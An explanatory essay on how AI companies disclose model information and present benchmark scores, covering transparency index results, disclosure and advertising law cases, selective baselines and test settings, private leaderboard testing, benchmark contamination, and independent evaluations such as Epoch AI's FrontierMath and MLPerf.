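When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it said the model beat its competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins" but published no model card. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google published a six-page card three weeks later, which one specialist in AI governance called "meager" and "worrisome". In May Google said that a fuller technical report would come once the final version of the model was available to everyone, and it published a longer document in late June.

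At an international summit in 2024, Google had promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations took part in testing. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that Google would not confirm whether the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

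Part of the dispute was about what counts as a "release". Google had called the March version a "preview", although the public could use it. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as it is publicly accessible, and to commit to a timetable for its safety reports.

Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model of 2025, and Nolan describes the model card as about as brief as Google's. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks.

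AI companies probably publish less technical detail partly because they release models so often. The 11 developers in the 2025 catalogue averaged nearly 13 releases each that year, although the count includes variants of the same model. Intel kept the basic design of the Pentium 4 for about six years, so a paper published a few months after the launch stayed useful for a long time. If an AI company takes three months to write a good paper, customers may be about to stop using the model it describes.

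A fast release schedule is a poor excuse for leaving out test settings. Google had results to compare with its competitors' on launch day, so someone had already run the tests and must have chosen the settings. Writing them down takes hours or days, while a full account of the training might take months.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Index is the best available record of how disclosure has changed, but its headline numbers should be interpreted carefully. The researchers choose 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run. They gather information on each company's main model, award a point for each indicator the company satisfies, and let the company respond before finalizing the score.

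| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports submitted by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own search for six | 41 | 95 |

No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026.

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method, which let companies earn points for information in reports written for the Index. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. For three companies, these disclosures accounted for about half their points.

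The fall in 2025 is also partly a matter of method. The researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies, all of which had been in the 2024 edition, averaged about 49. Without the newcomers, then, the average would have dropped from 58 to 49, about half as far as it did. (Five companies from 2024 were no longer in the Index, which complicates the comparison further.)

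Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the score of Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves and may have missed some. Missed information is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Anthropic also stopped submitting a report and lost only five points. Meta did submit a report in 2025, so its fall reflects some mixture of stricter indicators and less disclosure. Over the same period, IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, raised their scores considerably.

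A few changes don't depend on the scoring. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither the computing power nor the energy for its main model, even though it had the third-highest score in the Index. Wan and colleagues cite this as an example of a company withholding a kind of information it used to disclose.

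A high score also does not mean that a company has published a good technical paper. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Intel's paper on the Pentium 4 would have earned no points on these. Results for narrower groups of indicators are more useful for judging technical detail. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on the group covering the model itself, which includes its size and architecture.

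### Do open companies lose?

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, and still sells its models, which shows that some companies can disclose a lot without ruining their business. But IBM's customers are businesses that value documentation, and IBM does not compete with OpenAI or Google to have the most capable model. Its example therefore does not show that a leading company could disclose as much without serious commercial harm.

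DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is a better test. It released the weights of its R1 model, published a long account of the training and later put the paper through peer review. It continued to compete after doing so. DeepSeek scored only 32 in the Index, which covers much more than training methods. But it was a challenger, with more to gain from attention and less of a lead to protect.

The large number of downloadable models also partly weakens the argument for secrecy. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters and work out the architecture, so most of the releases in the 2025 catalogue disclosed the model's size and architecture, which OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. But the weights reveal little about how a model was trained, so a company can release them and still keep that secret.

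On this evidence, competition is a real reason to withhold training methods and data, at least for a company in the lead. It is a weak reason to withhold a model's size and hardly any reason to withhold test conditions.

Some company leaders have recently called for more openness. Ritchie and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in September 2026 that the company wanted to "be extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures are useful for following the pace of AI development, but they do not help a reader check a benchmark score.

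### Disclosure laws

New laws require companies to publish more, but mostly about risk. California's SB 53, which requires transparency reports, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but has no matching rule for claims about performance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state.

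The European Union's AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model's design, training and test results. However, the company only has to give the full documentation to regulators, when they ask for it, and a more limited version to businesses that build on the model. The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

None of the three laws requires a company that announces a score of 79% to publish the evidence for it.

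### Advertising law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they make it. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) explained that the amount of evidence needed depends on factors such as the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company must have tests at least as good as the ones it mentions. A company that makes a claim first and looks for evidence afterwards has broken the law, even if the claim turns out to be true.

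But the company does not have to publish the evidence it is required to have. The FTC normally requests it privately, and said in the same statement that it would rarely make such investigations public before they were complete.

The agency applied this rule to Workado, an Arizona company that sold an AI product for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing showed that the tool was around 53% accurate on non-academic text. If the test used equal numbers of human and machine texts, random guessing would have been about 50% accurate.

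The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing material. The 98% figure might have been roughly right for some kind of text, but a description of the test data would have shown customers that it did not apply to the text they mostly wanted to check.

Workado settled in 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued that August, forbids the company from making claims about how well its detection products work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep the test data, the test protocols, a record of any steps it took to avoid overlap between training and test data, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected use. These records would supply much of the testing section of a technical paper,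 but Workado has to show them only to the FTC.

The FTC's analysis of its proposed order described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this requirement, though one of its definitions still refers to a provision called "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish its tools' effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt with the problem.

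A Texas case shows that the public may learn little even when a regulator steps in. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that his office alleged the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. The office did not announce a measured rate of its own. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that the company paid no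 money but accepted stricter rules for its future marketing.

An outsider can at least work out how much evidence such a claim would need. Suppose the rate is per summary and reviewers find no severe errors in a random sample. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none in n summaries would be (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a sample, but reviewers would have had to compare about 300,000 of them with the patients' records or use a method that gave equally strong evidence. A published account of the testing would have let the hospitals see whether anyone had done this.

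Neither case involved a benchmark score for a leading AI model, and it is unclear how much evidence the FTC would expect for such a score. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and expects them to require information about a model's training as well as its testing.

### Securities law

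The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can also act against companies that mislead investors about AI. Lawyers call such exaggeration "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI, without admitting or denying the findings.

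In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, who had raised more than $40 million from investors and told them that the app used AI to complete purchases automatically. Federal prosecutors, who brought a criminal case at the same time, alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. A customer who received the correct order could not have known that a person had placed it. The evidence was in the company's internal records, which investigators can demand but readers of an announcement cannot.

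## How the performance figures in announcements are produced

Before a company publishes a benchmark score, its staff choose the benchmark, the baseline, the test configuration and the version of the model, and decide which results to show. Each choice can change the figure or how readers interpret it, so a company can make all of them in its own favour without publishing a false number.

### Choosing the benchmark

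Baack and colleagues give the best account of which benchmarks companies choose. They used a public leaderboard and a Stanford list of notable models to select 11 developers, read the main announcement for each of the 139 releases, and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release.

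The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. It appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter. Someone comparing two new models may therefore find few tests that both companies reported.

This pattern would appear if companies picked the tests that flattered them, but it could have other causes. The catalogue includes models that generate images, sound and video, which need their own tests, and companies had little time to adopt a benchmark published late in 2025. To show cherry-picking, a researcher would need the results that companies left out.

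If two companies run the same 20 benchmarks on equally good models, luck will put each model ahead on about ten, so each company can publish a table of ten wins and omit the losses. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o in May 2024 included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 two months earlier. He speculated that GPT-4o might have done worse than Claude on the other four.

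Companies also choose how to categorize a benchmark. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning". Elon Musk's company xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text". A claim that a model leads in reasoning may therefore be based on programming problems.

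Companies are creating a growing share of the tests. They accounted for 43.9% of the affiliations of the people who created the 231 benchmarks, and universities for 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made. A company that designs both the test and the model can choose tasks that suit the model. One advantage of in-house tests is that the company can keep the questions off the internet, where other models might learn them.

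The catalogue covers a single year and only the announcements, so it misses results that companies put in model cards or research papers. Only one author sorted the benchmarks by subject, although the others reviewed the choices. The paper also dates the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified to 2025, but OpenAI published it in August 2024, so the breakdowns by year may contain other mistakes. These problems do little to weaken the main finding that most benchmarks appear in only one company's announcements.

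### Choosing the baseline

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4. Opus scored 84.9% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, against 67% for GPT-4, and 60.1% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, against 52.9%. But GPT-4's figures came from its original launch a year earlier, and OpenAI had since replaced that version with GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

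Anthropic added a footnote saying that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan thought, from using the models, that Opus was slightly better than any version of GPT-4 at the time. The baseline was out of date, but readers who concluded that Opus was better may have been right.

A baseline can also be a group of people. OpenAI's GPT-4 report said that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 was close to the 90th percentile among people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July, and repeat takers tend to score lower than other candidates. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among those who passed. He also questioned how OpenAI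 had marked the essays, but the fall in percentile comes entirely from the change of comparison group.

Hardware companies can choose a baseline measured in different units. In April 2025 Google announced Ironwood, an AI chip, and claimed that a full installation of 9,216 chips had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Each chip can perform up to 4,614 trillion calculations a second, so a full installation can reach 42.5 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Google compared this with El Capitan's 1.742 exaflops.

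Data Center Dynamics pointed out that Google's figure was for calculations on 8-bit numbers and El Capitan's was for 64-bit numbers. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, which many scientific simulations need. An 8-bit number holds only one or two, which is often enough for running an AI model, and calculating with it takes much less circuitry. El Capitan's figure was also a measured result, while Google's was a theoretical maximum.

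The analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan, whom TechRadar quotes, estimated that El Capitan's theoretical maximum for 8-bit numbers was 87.36 exaflops. When the same kind of figure is used for both machines, Google's 24-fold lead for Ironwood becomes a roughly twofold deficit.

Some companies compare a new model with their own previous one. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it claimed to have matched the abilities of its year-old Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune, 2026). If the claim is true, Meta's methods have improved greatly. The comparison does not show whether Meta needs more or less computing power than its competitors, who also had a year to improve.

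### Setting up the test

The organisation behind the SPEC processor benchmarks sets much of the test configuration in advance, but AI companies mostly choose their own. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, but compared the result with scores that other models had achieved without this prompting. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in the same way as the others, it scored 87.2%. Claude 3 Opus had scored 86.8%, so GPT-4o's lead was 1.9 points in the announcement but 0.4 points when both models were tested the same way. The caption mentioned the step-by-step prompting, but Chan complained that it obscured the fact that the other models had not been prompted this way.

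When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported that the model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini had answered each question 32 times, with the most common answer used when enough of the 32 agreed, while GPT-4 had answered each question once. Google's technical report gave both models' scores under both methods. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with one answer, and Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32. Someone who read only the announcement could not have known that the ranking depended on the method.

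Even the rule for marking answers can change a model's score. In April 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting "The best answer is A" as a valid reply to a multiple-choice question. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Llama 4 Scout's score on the firm's overall index then rose from 36 to 43, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50. The firm had evidently been rejecting many of Scout's correct answers because of their phrasing.

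### Testing one version and releasing another

Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena calculates ratings from the votes, much as chess federations do from game results. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

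Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch post for Llama 4, advertised the Maverick model with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score, which uses the Elo rating system from chess, put the experimental version second on the leaderboard. But the version that people could download was different, and many of them found it less impressive.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In these, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then tested the standard Maverick, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

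The fall from second to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard have similar ratings. The experimental version came fifth in an Arena ranking that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, so style was part of its appeal, though probably not all of it.

Meta's figure was accurate, and the announcement included the words "experimental chat version", but readers had no particular reason to think that this version was unavailable. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions, and blamed the models' uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their set-ups. But when Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according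 to The Decoder.

An announced score may also differ from the released model's performance when a company announces the score months before the release, as OpenAI did with o3's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

### How much a score varies by chance

Even a perfectly fair test has a margin of error. GPQA Diamond, one of the most popular benchmarks of 2025, has 198 questions in chemistry, physics and biology, written so that a non-specialist cannot easily find the answers online. They are a small sample of all the questions its creators could have written. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the model's true success rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 85% on 198 questions:

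√(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The true rate will usually be within two standard errors of the score, so here it could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%. A two-point lead on this benchmark is a difference of four questions.

Both models answer the same 198 questions, which allows a more precise comparison than if each had answered a different set. With different sets, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.6 points (2.5 × √2). Suppose both models are right or both are wrong on 178 questions, and on the other 20 the leader is right 12 times and its rival 8 times. If the models were equally good, each of these 20 questions would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split 12–8 or more unevenly about half the time. The two-point lead is therefore almost no evidence that the leader is better. Readers cannot do this calculation from an announcement that gives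 only the two totals.

Sampling error is larger on shorter tests. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a score of 90% has a standard error of about 5.5 points. Companies often run the test many times and average the results, which reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers but not the error from having so few problems, because every run uses the same 30.

A score of 87% on MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, has a standard error of less than 0.3 points. Chan still thought that differences of less than a point on such benchmarks meant little, because the scores were too weakly related to a model's usefulness.

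### Publishing the best of many results

Near the end of development, a company typically has several candidate versions of its model. If it tests them all and publishes only the highest score, that score will probably be too high, because it is likely to be partly due to luck.

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and their scores are independent and normally distributed around the same true level. Each version has a 97.72% chance of scoring less than two standard deviations above that level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.9772²⁷, or about 54%, so there is about a 46% chance that at least one scores higher. On average, the best of the 27 scores about two standard deviations above the true level, even though it is no better than the others.

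Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 unnamed model versions on Arena in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4. Google had tested ten since January. Arena let companies test models privately and did not require them to publish the scores. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the 27 versions scored, or how many Meta seriously considered releasing.

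The calculation above gives a rough idea of how much luck could add to an Arena rating. If each version receives 3,000 votes and wins about half of them, the standard error of its vote share is √(0.25/3,000), or 0.9 percentage points. This is about 6 points on Arena's rating scale, so the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would gain about 13 points. A model rated 13 points above its opponent should win about 52% of the votes between them.

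Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger effect based on a simulation, but they described its result inconsistently. They reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in their summary of the findings, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the fuller account. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between versions, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the rough calculation here.

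In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model on Arena. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena objected, correctly, that this was ordinary statistical noise, since each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. But noise of this size can move a model several places on the leaderboard, so a headline that a model is "number two" is less reliable than the rating behind it.

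In a second trial, they entered two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in what voters like. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model, and that any substantial gain in rating has to come from real improvement. That argument is fair when the company releases the winning version, but with Llama 4, Meta advertised the rating of one version and offered another for download.

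Both sides have an interest in this dispute. Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

The part of a model's rating that came from luck shrinks as new votes come in. LMArena (2025) introduced a rule that if a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, the winner's rating stays "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes after release. If Arena still counts the original 3,000 votes, about three-fifths of the lucky gain, or 8 of the 13 points, would remain at that point, but the announcement will still show the launch-day figure.

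The same thing can happen with a fixed benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, where the standard error at 85% is 2.5 points, the best-scoring of 27 equally capable versions could gain up to about 5 points by chance. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong.

Companies can also train a model to suit a particular test. Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a model's training and raised its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark that imitates Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tests. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

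### Contaminated and faulty questions

Contamination, or training on the test questions, is a more serious problem. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was abandoning SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark it had published in 2024, because of contamination and because many of the tests rejected correct answers.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each based on a real bug report or feature request for a public software project. The model receives the report and the project's code, and must write a fix. It succeeds if the fixed program passes tests the model has not seen. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it.

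For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One would fail any program without a function called "get_annotation", although a programmer could fix the problem without a function of that name. Other tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

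The 59.4% applies only to the problems in the audit, which OpenAI had chosen because a model did poorly on them. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If a correct solution could pass those 82 only by luck or prior knowledge, the highest score a model could get without either would be about 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

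OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about the same amount over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

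OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5 had the correct solutions and tried various prompts on each model. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini gave one problem's description and exact fix when the prompt contained little more than the problem's identification number.

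This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it does not show how many points each gained as a result. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might also have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, because contamination can make rivals, especially open-weight models, look better than they are. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can examine, including from its own model.

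OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Faulty problems can raise or lower a score. Some of these raised scores because their tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass.

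Companies may keep using a benchmark after someone has found faults in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge. It found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the mentions of this benchmark in the 2025 announcements came after that review.

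### Accurate figures and large gaps

Chan, who lists many of these tricks, still thinks specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct" and that outright fraud is rare. He did not count cases, but the examples here mostly support him. GPT-4o did score 88.7% with step-by-step prompting, a version of Maverick had a rating of 1417, and Ironwood's 42.5 exaflops was a correct sum. The misleading part was usually the comparison or a condition missing from the headline.

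He also thinks that a large gap between two models is good evidence that the higher-scoring one is better. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. If models had failed every broken problem at the start and passed all of them at the end, that would explain about 30 points and leave 27 that came from sound problems. Contamination might account for some of the rest, but OpenAI found much less of it in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. Programming models almost certainly improved a good deal in those eight months.

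A large gap between two performance figures is informative only if both measure the same thing in roughly the same way. Google's 24-fold lead over El Capitan, the largest gap of all, disappeared when both machines used 8-bit numbers.

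## What independent evaluation can and cannot check

An independent evaluation is a test that people outside the company design and run, stating who paid for it and on what terms they got access. Testers can give every company's model the same questions, number of tries and amount of computing power, which removes many of the advantages a company can give itself in an announcement. Anything else they can learn depends on what the company gives them. Some testers have only its published results, while a few have worked inside its offices.

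### Running open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can test the model without the company's help and without showing the company the results first. Someone else can repeat the test on the same weights years later.

Testers can also look for contamination by writing new questions. GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems, all available online. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote 1,205 new problems of the same kind and difficulty and tested a range of models on both sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

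Testing with new questions works on closed models too, but the company receives a copy of the questions. A tester who has the model's weights can keep the questions private, and can also measure the probability the model assigns to each word of an old benchmark. If the model assigns a much higher probability to the published wording than to a paraphrase, that wording was probably in its training data.

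Running a large model is expensive. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte AI chips can hold together. Many testers therefore rent the model from a hosting provider, which may have compressed it. The bigger limitation is that the most capable models are closed, so testers cannot get copies of the models whose announcements attract the most attention.

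### Testing through a public interface

Outsiders test a closed model by paying to send it questions, as any customer would. They receive its answers and sometimes a summary of its reasoning. The research group Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis do this, while Arena collects votes from the public. These evaluators can publish without the company's approval, but the company can change the model between tests. It can also offer testers a version that customers never get, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed how private testing on Arena can favour large companies.

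Outside testers often publish margins of error, which announcements usually omit. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score. It gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1 (90% range 145.3 to 148.5) and the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). o3 was probably the better model on these tests, but this isn't certain because the ranges overlap.

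### o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of over 25%; other models were then solving less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI found that it solved about 10%.

The two tests used different sets of problems. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180, while its own test used 290. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 25% on 180 problems and 10% on 290. The standard errors of those scores are about 3.2 and 1.8 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is about four times that. However, the newer set may have been harder.

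The computing budget probably mattered more. OpenAI had said in December that the high score came from an "aggressive" setting, which used far more computing per problem than usual. Its chart also showed a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later measured. The released model was also different. OpenAI staff said they had adjusted it for speed and everyday use, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a different benchmark, reported that the released one was smaller.

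In an ordinary test by Epoch AI, the product released to customers solved well under half as many of the problems as OpenAI had reported in December. This does not show that the December figure was false. Nobody outside OpenAI could have measured the product's performance in December, because it was not yet available.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about it. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI kept some back to check for signs that it had. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open. Outsiders had good reason to worry about the arrangement, but four months after the announcement Epoch AI published a score that embarrassed OpenAI.

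### Muse Wonder and the cost of guessing

Meta introduced its Muse Wonder model on 12 October 2026, along with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of test, and in November gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65.

These scores do not refute Meta's claim. The claim was about agent tasks, which are only part of what the index covers. Also, the score of 44 is not for the Full version, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after Meta's announcement. But anyone who took "state-of-the-art" to mean that Muse Wonder was the best model overall would be wrong by a wide margin.

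Artificial Analysis also measures what each test costs to run. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on the same index, at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task. Many customers would care more about the difference in cost than about the eight-point difference in scores.

Launch tables also often omit how a model responds to questions it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In tests from October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

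Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other 4%. On the other 40 questions, the first would give about 24 wrong answers and admit ignorance 16 times, while the second would give about 2 wrong answers and admit ignorance 38 times. An announcement that reported only accuracy would give both models 60%. The hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

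### Audited tests for AI hardware

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for AI hardware run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has much stricter rules than most tests of AI models. Companies test their own machines and submit the results with their code and a description of the system. Before publication, the other companies in the round can examine the submission, and as competitors they have a strong motive to find mistakes. In the tests of running models rather than training them, an auditor may also check a few submissions in detail.

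In MLPerf's "closed" division, every company has to run the same model and reach a set accuracy, so none can gain speed by using an easier model. An "open" division allows other methods. For training, MLPerf measures how long a system takes to reach a target quality. That time varies by chance, so companies run the test several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest, which prevents them from publishing only their luckiest run.

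MLPerf also separates systems that customers can get now from previews and internal research systems. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to label its December figure for o3 as coming from a model that was not yet available.

When AMD launched its MI300X chip in December 2023, it claimed that a server with eight of them ran Meta's Llama 2 model 1.4 times as fast as a similar server with Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia objected that AMD had not used Nvidia's best software. In August 2024, AMD published its first MLPerf results for the chip, which it said were within 2–3% of the H100 server's on the same model. The launch comparison measured response time, while the MLPerf comparison measured total output, so the MLPerf results do not prove the earlier figure wrong. But in MLPerf each company had tuned its own machine, so AMD could not choose a weak baseline.

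Companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter, and a chip maker can stay out altogether. The results also do little to help someone choose between AI models, since every machine in the closed division runs the same models.

### Tests that the company arranges

A company can also arrange for outsiders to test its product, as in Appen's 2026 test of the SubQ model. These testers may get access before the public does. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of o3 had received early versions as well as candidates for the final release. The organisations it said it works with include the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, the nonprofit METR, which tests advanced models, and the safety research group Apollo Research.

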